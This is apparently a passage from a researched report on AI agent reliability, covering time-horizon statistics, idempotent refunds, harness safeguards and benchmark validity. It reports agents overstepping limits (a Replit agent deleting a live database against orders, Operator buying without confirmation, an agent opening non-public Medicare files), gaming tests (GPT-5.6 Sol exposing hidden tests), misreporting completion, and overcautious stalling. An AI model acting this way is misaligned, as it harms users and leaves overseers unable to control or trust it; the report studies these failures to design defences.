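| Claude Opus 4.5, original tasks | 4 h 49 min | 93 min | 27 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6, enlarged task set | 11 h 59 min | 3 h 52 min | About 1 h 10 min |

Ord considered the result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet close enough, given the noise in the data. The later results differ from the model's predictions by a factor of more than three. Noise in the 50% horizon alone probably doesn't explain this. To predict Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes, the model would need a 50% horizon of 84 minutes, but the bottom of METR's 95% interval is 109 minutes (METR, 2026). However, the 80% horizon is also uncertain.

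Some of the gap comes from failures on very easy tasks. METR's curve predicts almost certain success on these, so a few failures flatten the fitted curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell to 9 hours and its 80% horizon rose to over 2 hours, a ratio much closer to Ord's. Unless the tasks are faulty, failures on easy tasks are important evidence for an airline, because most refunds are easy and should almost never fail. A forecaster might still treat these failures as a distortion.

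Ord has since changed his mind. In Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton that adds a second number, k, to the model:

```
success rate at length t = (1/2)^((t / h)^k)
```

When k is 1, this is the half-life model. When k is below 1, the risk of failure per minute falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. With k at 0.6, the predicted 80% horizon for Opus 4.5 is 44 minutes, closer to the measured 27 minutes but still too long. Ord found that result puzzling and thought it might be noise.

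### Differences between tasks

An agent's apparent risk of failure can fall with task length even if the agent doesn't become safer as it works. Ord's original paper mentions in passing that some tasks may be riskier per minute than others. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half its tasks and 16 hours on the rest, with constant risk in each group. Across all the tasks, its 50% horizon is about 3 hours and its 80% horizon about 40 minutes, a ratio of 0.22. On three-hour tasks, it completes 88% of the easier ones and 12.5% of the harder ones. The apparent risk falls with length because successes on longer tasks come increasingly from the easier group.

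Tasks of similar length do differ this much. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This puts it between agents A and B.

The success curve alone can't show whether risk changes within a task or only between tasks. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a curve with β below 1, like those for Opus 4.5 and 4.6, is compatible with falling, constant or rising risk during each task. Repeated runs can help separate these possibilities. If the risk in each task is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed twice on one-hour tasks as once on two-hour tasks, because either way it faces two hours of risk. If risk falls during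 a task, the second hour is safer than the first, so two successes on one-hour tasks are less likely than one on two-hour tasks, and if risk rises, they are more likely.

Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no clear sign of falling risk for any model. On the original tasks, all five leading models showed rising risk. On the enlarged set, nine of ten leading models showed rising risk across all the tasks, but none did across only the tasks that people had completed under timed conditions. The test assumes that long and short tasks have the same mix of difficulty, which nobody can check from these data. The work is also a single-author preprint whose mathematics and code came largely from AI assistants. Zhao's results cast doubt on Ord's revised claim but don't establish that risk rises.

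Differences in difficulty between tasks of similar length also make the 80% horizon hard to estimate. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of 21 minutes on tasks of average difficulty for their length, but only 0.8 minutes on tasks picked at random. METR researchers replied that their curve already reflects much of this variation, because they fit it to every task. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar statistical model and got 80% horizons for recent LLMs about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss had counted errors in the estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty.

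The time a task takes a person is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks, while difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Extending an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### Straying from the usual path

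Horizons show how often agents fail, but not what happens during a failed run. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) studies this using records from Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 tasks in software such as Gmail, Notion and BigQuery. The tasks average about 20 rounds of tool calls. Each of 22 models attempted each task three times, and 2,286 model-task pairs had a full set of runs.

| Result of the three runs | Pairs | Share |
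|---|---|---|
| All succeeded | 286 | 12.5% |
| Mixed | 515 | 22.5% |
| All failed | 1,485 | 65.0% |

Models succeeded at least once in 801 pairs, but in 64% of those they also failed at least once, so a model that could do a task usually couldn't do it every time. These mixed pairs account for only about 15% of all failed runs. The other failures came from tasks the model never completed, although it might have completed some of them with more than three attempts.

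Lee defined the canonical path for each task as the set of tools that more than half of the successful runs used. Lee left out runs by models from the same family as the one under study, so that a model wasn't judged against a standard set by its own family's runs. A run's adherence is the number of tools it shares with the canonical set, divided by the number of tools in either. If successful refund runs usually look up the booking, read the policy, issue the refund and message the customer, a run that doesn't read the policy but adds a web search has an adherence of 3/5, or 0.6.

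Lee then compared successful and failed runs by the same model on the same task, so differences in ability or difficulty couldn't explain the result. Adherence was 0.06 higher on average in successful runs. This gap appeared only around the three-quarter mark, with no clear difference in the first half of the run. Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs can diverge within a few words, but in Toolathlon the differences in tool choice associated with failure came much later. After one unusual tool call, the next was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be unusual.

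Lee concludes that agents drift off the path through many small departures, which reinforce each other and cause the failure. Lee assumes that runs of the same model on the same task differ only by chance. That makes the runs comparable at the start, but it doesn't show that leaving the path causes failure. An agent might send a wrong argument early on, get an error, and as a result both try unusual tools and fail. The late gap fits this explanation at least as well. Repeated unusual calls could also be harmless, such as when an agent reads ten web pages in a row with the same tool.

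Lee acknowledges that some unobserved factor could cause both the straying and the failure. To test this, Lee proposes copying each run at the three-quarter mark, steering one copy back towards the usual tools and leaving the other alone. Lee also estimates that restarting the third of runs with the lowest adherence at that point would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. This estimate has not been tested in a trial, and it assumes that restarted runs would follow the path as closely as successful ones do.

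### How fast reliability is rising

The strongest evidence of rapid improvement is the growth of the 80% horizon, which the UK AI Security Institute estimated in May 2026 was doubling about every four months. At that pace, the tasks an agent can complete four times out of five become eight times as long each year. Earlier growth was slower, but then too the 80% horizon grew about as fast as the 50% horizon. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found that they doubled every 204 and 207 days, respectively. These findings seem to conflict with the slow rise in consistency that Rabanser and colleagues measured at Princeton.

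Both findings can be right. The 50% and 80% horizons come from one curve, so they grow at the same rate whenever the curve moves towards longer tasks without changing shape. When METR compared different curves, the one that best predicted unseen results gave every model the same slope, which fixes the ratio between the horizons. The 80% trend therefore largely repeats the 50% trend.

As the curve moves, an agent goes from always failing a typical task, to getting mixed results, to always succeeding. If as many tasks enter the mixed group as leave it, accuracy rises while consistency stays the same. METR's horizon tracks where the mixed group lies, and Princeton's outcome consistency depends on the group's size. The Princeton tests also cover things a horizon doesn't, such as rewording and confidence.

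On tasks of a fixed length, reliability improves as the horizon grows. With β at 0.6, each doubling of the horizon multiplies the odds of success by about 1.5. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time on half-hour tasks would reach 86% after one doubling and 98% after six. Six doublings would take two years at the recent pace, and each further tenfold cut in failures would take about 22 months. These estimates agree with Karpathy's view that each extra nine of reliability takes a similar amount of work, but they assume the curve keeps its shape at high success rates, where there is little evidence.

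METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR expects the trend at higher success rates to be similar, but the length of the 99% horizon is uncertain. Ord reports that METR's curve and Hamilton's fit the data about equally well, yet Hamilton's gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's. An airline that needs 99% of its refunds to be right therefore can't use these curves to determine which tasks are short enough for an agent to handle that reliably.

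Very long horizons are also uncertain because of limits in the tasks used to measure them. METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026 and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. None of those tasks takes a person more than 30 hours, and people had completed only about 5 of the 30 longest under timed conditions.

METR has since tried to extend the range. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities continued to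 grow exponentially, but models were weaker at work that called for judgement. For example, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful.

The writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such charts greatly overstate what agents can do in real work. He reports that OpenAI's 80% horizon on its own internal work grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. The data cover only four months at one company, and staff may hand over messier work as agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. But the finding fits METR's own results on judgement, and it concerns actual work rather than tasks chosen because software can grade them.

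The pace of improvement is also of little use for estimating an agent's time horizon in a particular job. METR found that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which an agent operates a computer by looking at the screen than for software tasks. If an airline's agent has to click through an old booking program instead of calling `lookup_booking`, its horizon could be minutes when a programmer's agent has a horizon of hours.

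## What changes when the agent can act on real systems

An agent's failure on a benchmark task has no lasting effect, because the evaluation harness resets the database before the next run. In deployment, the same failure can result in a cancelled seat, a payment to the wrong card or a false promise to a customer. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trustworthy Agentic AI* that people can usually check and correct a chatbot's false statement. An agent with account access can turn the same mistake into an action that is hard to reverse, and may repeat it before anyone notices.

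If the refund agent tells an employee that the airline owes $321 on booking K7M2QX, she can check the booking and see that the correct figure is $312. If the agent instead calls `issue_refund` with 321, the airline pays the wrong amount before anyone checks it. Engineers call such a change outside the program a side effect. Side effects also change what the agent reads next. If it cancels the wrong passenger's seat, the next lookup returns a booking without that passenger and no sign that the cancellation was a mistake.

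*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) classifies side effects by whether a later action can reverse them and whether software can delay them. The airline can release a seat it reserved by mistake, perhaps for a fee. It can't recall a message once a customer has read it, but the agent's harness can delay sending it until the rest of the task has succeeded. A refund is only sometimes reversible, because the airline can ask for the money back but the customer may refuse.

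### A refund paid twice

A refund can go wrong even when the agent picks the right booking and amount. In this example, the payment company treats every request as new.

| Step | The airline's agent | The payment company |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The harness requests a refund of $312 | Pays $312 |
| 2 | The harness waits 30 seconds and receives nothing | Sends a confirmation, which the network loses |
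| 3 | The harness adds "refund timed out" to the context | Has a record of one refund |
| 4 | The model calls `issue_refund` again | Pays another $312 |
| 5 | The model tells the customer, "We have refunded $312" | Has a record of two refunds, totalling $624 |

The retry in step 4 is a reasonable guess. The original request might never have arrived, and the customer would then need a retry. It might have succeeded, as it did here, or it might still be waiting in a queue. The agent receives the same timeout in all three cases.

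The standard remedy is to make the refund an idempotent operation, meaning one that has the same effect whether it is carried out once or several times. The harness attaches a unique label, called an idempotency key, to the refund and sends the same key with every attempt:

```
key = new_unique_key()
save(key, "K7M2QX", 312)
repeat up to max_attempts times:
    reply = issue_refund("K7M2QX", 312, key)
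    if reply arrives: return reply
return "outcome unknown: send to staff"
```

When the second request arrives, the payment company recognises the key and does not pay again. Stripe, another payment company, explains in its guide *Idempotent requests* that its servers save the first result for each key and return it whenever the key is reused. The retry in step 4 would therefore return the confirmation that the network lost in step 2. Stripe's *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency* describes this case, and Adyen's *API idempotency* describes the same guarantee for payments retried after a timeout. Stripe saves errors too, so retrying with the same key may only return the original error.

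Adyen also has accounting rules that catch most double processing of changes to existing payments. A rule that refunds can't exceed the fare would block the second $312 refund in this example, but it wouldn't block a second $100 refund if the airline had agreed to refund only part of the fare.

A key works only if it stays the same across attempts. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) calculates the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and a time interval, so a retry in the next interval gets a different key. If each interval lasts an hour, a refund attempted at 11:59:50 and retried at 12:00:20 is paid twice. Saving one key before the first attempt, as in the outline, avoids this.

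The external service also has to honour the key. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah et al., 2026) tested two small Llama models on 12 tasks, once normally and once with a lost confirmation. The agents succeeded in 83.5% of normal runs. When a confirmation went missing, they recovered in only 46.7% of the cases they could otherwise complete. With the three services that recognised keys, agents with keys always recovered and never duplicated anything. In five other tasks, the services ignored the keys and had no other protection, and all 400 trials with keys produced a duplicate. The low recovery rate therefore reflects the choice of services as well as the ability of the models.

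### Why telling the agent to be careful isn't enough

An airline could instead instruct the agent to check the payment record before retrying. That would prevent the double refund in the example, because the first refund is already on record. The check fails if the first request is still queued.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that checking cannot fully solve this problem unless the delay has a known limit. Suppose an agent without keys always completes a refund within ten minutes when the original request is lost. It must then send another request within those ten minutes. If the original request is instead delayed by an hour, the agent sees the same timeout and the same empty payment record for the first ten minutes, so it also sends another request. The customer eventually receives both refunds.

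Li measured how often agents duplicate actions by testing nine recent models on simulated services for billing, email, support tickets, social media, databases and software deployment. When the service acted but its reply was lost, the six strongest models duplicated the action in only 0.5% of runs, because they usually checked before retrying. When the request was still in progress, they duplicated it in 56% of runs. GPT-6 Astra did best with these delayed requests but still duplicated 25% of them. Most of the duplicates were actions such as emails and tickets, because refunds in this simulation were already safe to repeat.

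In a separate experiment with four of the models, Li kept the tasks the same but changed the services and the harness. One change let the services accept a key for every action that was unsafe to repeat. The other added a guard to the harness, code that checks before repeating an action and attaches keys where the service accepts them. The table shows the share of runs with a duplicate.

| What happened to the request | Original services | Original services with guard | Keys accepted everywhere | Keys and guard |
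|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service acted, but the reply was lost | 9% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Service acted, but reported an error | 21% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Service completed half of a batch | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Service acted 90 seconds later | 61% | 68% | 9% | 7% |
| Network delivered the request twice | 74% | 74% | 7% | 0% |

The guard eliminated duplicates when an immediate check could show what had happened. It didn't help with delayed or doubled requests, which only the external service can make safe. Agents readily used keys when services accepted them. In the runs with delayed requests, none of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key for the retry.

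Waiting before checking works if the delay is short and known. When every delay was 90 seconds, a two-minute wait led to exactly one action in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even a one-hour wait led to exactly one action in only 84% of runs. Keys alone did so in 92% and took under a minute on average.

Instructions did help in some cases. Every task in Li's main experiment ended with a sentence asking the agent to do everything exactly once. Removing that sentence raised the duplicate rate from 12% to 22% for faults that a check could resolve, mostly because the weaker models became less careful. But adding five more sentences of advice about reliability changed the overall success of GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 by no more than a point, because these models already checked and no advice could help them see a request that was still in a queue.

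A model may not use a valid key even when it has one. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave OpenAI models a timed-out request and told them that repeating it with its original key was safe. The prompt also contained a second key that offered no protection. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the right key in 39 of 40 decisions when the second key was labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was labelled "Candidate recovery key". GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra always chose correctly. The experiment used four tasks with the models' reasoning switched off, so it doesn't show how often such mistakes happen in practice. An airline can avoid this risk by having the harness attach the key instead of the model.

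### What a deployment needs

Keys protect single calls, but an airline must also handle crashes, half-finished tasks and requests the agent should never make. The model can help with most of these problems, but it can't enforce any of the protections.

| Property | Model | Harness | External service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Durable state and resumption | Loses its context in a crash | Saves calls, keys and results | Keeps its own record |
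| All-or-nothing completion or compensation | Can propose how to undo a step | Holds back or reverses steps | Must offer a way to cancel |
| Verification of effects | Can request a check | Can force a check | Must provide an up-to-date record |
| Truthful completion reports | Reports what it has seen | Can build the report from records | Supplies the records |
| Narrow permissions | Can't enforce them | Restricts tools and arguments | Enforces credentials |
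| Approval before irreversible acts | Can ask, but may forget | Pauses the call | Can require a second sign-off |
| Spending and step limits | Can't enforce them | Counts steps and spending | Can cap payments |
| A working stop | Can obey an instruction to stop | Ends the loop | Can revoke credentials |

Durable state is a record of the task that survives a crash, and resumption means continuing from that record. A harness that restarts without this record may repeat the whole task. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, lists repeating irreversible actions after a restart as a known failure. The harness needs to save the idempotency key with the call, or the restarted agent will send the same refund under a new key.

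All-or-nothing completion matters when a task has several steps. Suppose a customer wants to move to a later flight. The agent cancels her seat and then finds that the later flight is full. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) defines a unit of work that takes effect only if the whole task meets its conditions. Otherwise, the software rolls back the steps or compensates for them with new actions that offset the old ones, such as rebooking the original seat. Compensation can fail because another customer may have taken the seat. Reserving the new seat before cancelling the old one would avoid the problem.

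Verification means checking that an action had the intended effect rather than trusting the tool's reply. It works better when the record the agent checks is up to date. In Li's tests with lost replies, agents that checked an up-to-date record before retrying caused duplicates in 0.8% of runs, compared with 13.4% when the record was delayed. Overall, agents caused fewer duplicates when they had no record to check (13%) than when they had one (about 30%), because without a record they usually asked a person for help.

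A completion report is truthful if it matches what happened. In 90% of Li's runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task complete, and in 80% it also listed nothing as uncertain. Some of these agents couldn't have known about the duplicate, because an agent receives an ordinary confirmation when the network delivers its request twice. Even so, an employee who reads only the report would have no reason to look for the second payment. A harness can fill in the report's amount from the payment record and mark a refund as "unknown" until the harness has checked it.

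Narrow permissions restrict what the agent can do in each run, for example to one customer's booking. They need to cover reading as well as writing. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads system logs containing a password-like key, summarises them and prepares to post the summary in a team chat. Each step is a normal part of the agent's job, but together they would leak the key.

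The airline needn't require approval for every action. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) requires explicit authorisation only for actions that no later action can compensate for, such as sending an email. Someone has to decide in advance which actions these are, because agents might not take more care when the stakes are higher. After an ambiguous fault, Li's agents repeated irreversible actions without checking in 9.6% of runs and reversible ones in 6.3%. The difference could be due to chance, but the agents showed no sign of taking extra care with irreversible actions.

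Limits on steps and spending contain the damage when other safeguards fail, but they have to apply to the right total. A $500 cap on each refund would allow both $312 payments, while capping total refunds for a booking at its fare would block the second.

A stop control has to operate outside the model to work. Typing "stop" into the conversation only adds text to the context, which the model may ignore. The harness can end the loop, but a refund request it has already sent may still go through. To shut the agent out completely, the airline also has to revoke the agent's credentials at the payment company. Staff can then use the saved record to find half-finished tasks.

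### Tests of undoable actions

Software that undoes agents' actions is still uncommon. *Always-On Agents* found that only 27 of the 435 works it surveyed offered any form of rollback. Three 2026 projects tested such software with promising results, but mostly in small experiments designed by the teams that built it.

Cordon applies an agent's file changes to a separate copy and holds its outgoing messages in an outbox. At the end of the task, it checks all the planned effects together, then releases or discards them. Chen and colleagues ran 45 workflows in which an unprotected agent always broke policy. Cordon stopped all 45 before any harm, while adapted versions of existing defences stopped 14. The perfect score is less impressive because the team designed the workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon looks for.

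A separate test measured recovery from five scripted mistakes. After Cordon undid the damage, the task could continue in all 15 trials. A basic restore with Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, never succeeded because it left stray files behind. A more thorough Git clean-up succeeded in 12 trials. None of these methods can retrieve a message after it has been sent.

Atomix delays irreversible actions in a similar way but carries out reversible ones immediately and compensates for them if the task fails. For the refund agent, it could hold the message "We have refunded $312" until the refund had gone through. Mohammadi and colleagues tested Atomix on 30 tasks from the simulated shop in *τ-bench*, with faults in 30% of tool calls. Agents using it finished 17 tasks without leaving duplicates or other leftover effects. Most alternatives finished two or fewer, but one that replays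 the run from saved checkpoints finished 16, so Atomix has no clear lead over it in recovering from faults.

Atomix's results for irreversible actions are stronger. In a separate email test, it blocked all 500 messages that should not have gone out and released all 500 that should have. This protection depends on developers classifying each action correctly. If they label a message as reversible, Atomix sends it at once.

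*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes software that undoes an agent's actions instead of leaving that to the agent. It logs every tool call and, if the task can't be completed, runs the matching compensating actions in reverse order. In the hardest test, the agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so the other two had to be cancelled. Agents without the software failed all three attempts, even with detailed instructions on recovery. With it, an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in two of three attempts, but one built on GPT-5.4 failed every time.

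Three attempts per model are too few to compare the models. Most of the team works for WSO2, a software vendor. If the software can't find a compensating action for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. This default is dangerous because the software would treat a message to a customer as harmless.

### Three incidents

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, reported that a coding agent from Replit had deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. He had told the agent not to change anything without permission. The agent told him that the data couldn't be restored, but he later restored it.

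The agent ran a destructive command and then made a false statement about recovery. The deletion mattered because the agent could write to the live database while developing the application, and the only safeguard was an instruction. In response, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. With that separation, the same mistake would destroy only test data.

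The second case involved much less money. In February 2025, Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at the *Washington Post*, asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, to find cheap eggs. It bought a dozen through the delivery service Instacart for $31.43, including delivery and other charges. Operator mistakenly treated a request to search as permission to buy, and skipped the confirmation that OpenAI had designed it to request. It was able to buy the eggs because it was using a signed-in account with a saved payment card. A card with no available balance, or an approval step outside the model, would have prevented the purchase.

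In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme for older people. This error was serious because the agent was connected to an outside system and the controls on the files failed to keep it out. Opening a file may not change it, but its contents enter the agent's context, and the agent can copy them elsewhere in later steps. OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed in 2026 that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests.

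In each case, better judgement by the model would have prevented the harm, but so would narrower access.

### What restrictions cost

Every restriction also blocks or delays some useful work. In Cordon's tests, approving every risky action added about six seconds, or 22.7%, to the average task. A real employee may take hours to respond. If an airline pays 1,000 refunds a day and each approval takes a minute, staff will spend almost 17 hours a day on approvals.

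Employees who review an agent's proposed refunds may also stop paying attention. If 1% of the proposals are wrong, an employee approves 99 for every one she should reject. Syed and colleagues list approval fatigue and automation bias (trusting a machine's suggestions too readily) among the risks of human oversight, but they don't measure either. Approval is probably most useful for a small number of large or unusual payments, where the employee has time to look at the booking.

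An agent can also be too cautious. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Luna caused no duplicates but left 18 of 40 requests unresolved, even though a safe retry was available. An unresolved request can mean that a customer never receives a refund. Adding a safety layer can also make the model behave worse. When GPT-6 Sol was told that Li's guard would check before any retry, it asked people for help less often, and its duplicates on delayed requests rose from 50% to 71%.

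Narrow permissions can also block legitimate requests. An agent that can open only one booking can't help a family whose tickets are split across two. The airline could let it read both bookings if the customer has proved her identity for each, while still limiting each refund to the fare on that booking. The agent still wouldn't have access to every customer's records. Until someone anticipates the case and writes that rule, the agent has to pass the family to staff.

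## Why evaluations can overstate readiness

An airline needs to know how well its agent works before deciding how much access to give it, and the usual evidence is a test score. Suppose the refund agent passes 90 of 100 test requests. To conclude that it will handle about 90% of real requests correctly, the airline has to accept four claims.

| Claim | How it could be false |
|---|---|
| The recorded successes were real | The agent found the expected refund amounts in a file on the test server |
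| The score reflects the task | The test passes an agent that ignores a request it should have refused |
| The task resembles the work | The test covers refunds for one passenger, but many customers book for a family |
| The test conditions resemble use | The simulated customer always supplies the right booking code |

The inference fails if even one claim is false. Repeating the same test doesn't help, because repetition reduces only the effect of chance.

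### Whether the successes were real

A demonstration can mislead without containing anything false. If an agent succeeds 20% of the time and a presenter records ten attempts, there is an 89% chance that at least one succeeds. The presenter can then show only a successful recording, and viewers won't know about the other attempts.

The same kind of selection can affect claims that AI systems write publishable research, as Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* Papers cost little to generate, so a developer can submit many and announce the acceptances without mentioning the rejections. Acceptance also depends partly on luck. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, twice had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been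 rejected in a repeat of the process. Some developers do report their failures. Sakana, for example, reported that it submitted three papers by its AI Scientist-v2 system to a 2025 workshop and that one scored above the acceptance threshold.

An agent can also produce the right answer without doing the task. Princeton University found three ways its harness for GAIA, the set of 165 research questions, exposed the answers or helped the agent find them. The harness kept each answer in a file the agent could open. Some folder names revealed which benchmark the questions came from. Copies of the answers were also online, and in many cases the agent went straight to one. Princeton closed all three routes before its final runs, but it doesn't report how much they had raised earlier scores.

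A model may even have learned the answers in training. SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 real software bugs, comes from public projects whose fixes are also public. For *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each problem over up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or the exact wording of some problems. Gemini 3 Flash recited one fix when given only the problem's ID.

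GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the problem description didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. These results establish that models had memorised some problems, but not how much of their scores depended on memorisation.

Cheating during a test can have a far larger effect. When METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended on how it counted the runs in which the model cheated.

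| How METR counts a cheating run | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. On one task, Sol's intermediate submissions included code that revealed the hidden tests. On another, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had run in the same harness.

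METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust. Counting cheating as failure assumes that Sol couldn't have honestly solved the tasks it cheated on. Counting it as success treats skill at breaking tests as skill at writing software. Leaving out the runs with cheating removes all the data for several long tasks, which matter most when the horizon is long.

For an airline interested in reliability, counting these runs as failures makes the most sense, because an agent that marks a refund as paid without paying it hasn't done its job. But METR believes that the rate of cheating also depends on the wording of the prompts and task instructions, so the rate may be different in the airline's own harness.

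### Whether the score reflects the task

Even when nobody cheats, a flawed test can produce a misleading score. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) set out two conditions for a sound score. Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Outcome validity means that the grader reports a success if and only if the agent succeeded. The team checked ten popular benchmarks and found task validity flaws in seven and outcome validity flaws in seven. On one of them, SWE-Lancer, an agent could score 100% without completing any tasks.

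Some customers in *τ-bench*'s simulated airline ask for things the policy forbids, such as a change to a ticket that doesn't allow one. The correct final database is then the same as the original, so an agent that sends empty replies passes these tasks. Zhu and colleagues found that such an agent passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o.

The useless agent would look even better on a measure of reliability. Because it does the same thing every time, its pass^k should stay at 38% as k increases, while GPT-4o's falls. An airline could make the same mistake in its own tests. If 40 of 100 test customers aren't entitled to a refund and the grader checks only the payment record, an agent that never answers anyone scores 40%.

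The airline tasks also contain errors that count against good agents. When Princeton researchers left out the 24 tasks with known grading errors, the safety and predictability scores of almost all the agents improved, which suggests that some of the recorded failures came from errors in the benchmark.

Partial credit can produce a high score for no work at all. Ding, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *FDE-Bench*, tested whether agents could configure an application so that it runs as a live service. The score has four equal parts:

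```
score = 0.25 × (b + b·r + b·r·e + b·r·c)
```

The service has to build (b), start and stay up (r), behave correctly (e) and meet the rest of the specification (c). Each letter is 1 if the service passes that stage and 0 if it doesn't. If the service fails to build or start, it gets no credit for later stages.

In 66 of the 136 tasks, the agent writes the configuration from scratch, and in the other 70 it repairs a broken one. A broken service may still build and start, so making no changes earned an average score of 0.418 on the repair tasks, even though it fully repaired none of the services. On the tasks that start from scratch, making no changes earned an average of 0.004.

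Ding and colleagues reported this floor themselves, and it changes how to read the other scores. Claude Sonnet 5's average of 0.943 on repairs covers about 90% of the distance between doing nothing and a perfect score, while its 0.761 on tasks from scratch covers about 76%. Repairs still look easier, but the gap is smaller than in the raw scores. The share of tasks that pass every stage avoids the problem, because doing nothing earns 0%. On that measure, the seven models averaged 82.0% on repairs and 51.3% on tasks from scratch.

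An early version of the benchmark had a worse flaw. Its hidden checks tested for 61 specific values, 58 of which appeared in the specifications that agents could read. A program that only copied the specification into configuration files solved the pilot tasks. Ding and colleagues discarded those results and required every released task to be resistant to copying.

### Whether the task resembles the work

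A coding agent passes a SWE-bench Verified problem when its code change passes a set of automated tests. A real project accepts a change only when a maintainer responsible for the code agrees to merge it. To compare the two standards, METR (2026) had four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects review 296 changes by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

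The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the approval rates for AI changes by 0.68, so a rate of 34% becomes 50%. After this adjustment, the approval rate was still about 24 percentage points below the automatic score, and roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests weren't good enough to merge.

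The maintainers rejected some changes for poor style or for ignoring the project's standards, which the tests were not designed to detect. They rejected others for breaking unrelated code or failing to fix the fault, errors that better tests could have caught.

METR doesn't claim that agents are incapable of passing such a review. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, while a human developer usually revises a change after the first comments. METR thinks better prompts could fix many of the style problems. The newest models in the study are also from 2025, and later ones may do better. The study measures the gap between passing the tests and writing an acceptable first draft, which matters most to a company that plans to use agents' code without reviewing it.

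Research involves more work that no automatic test covers. In many benchmarks of AI research, an agent has to improve a given measure, such as the training speed of a small model, and agents have beaten human experts at some of these tasks. But a researcher also has to choose which ideas to test and notice when one has failed. Kirgis and colleagues tried to measure these skills with what they call a shadow evaluation. They gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. Each agent had six days and $3,000 of model use, plus computing time for experiments. Researchers who had written the papers then graded the agents' work as conference reviewers.

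The agents did the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced two complete papers. The original authors rejected both, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had begun with ideas close to the authors' own, but within ten hours they had tried the most ambitious ones on small or artificial datasets and abandoned them. AI reviewing tools pointed out many of the weaknesses the authors later criticised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their claims instead of changing their approach.

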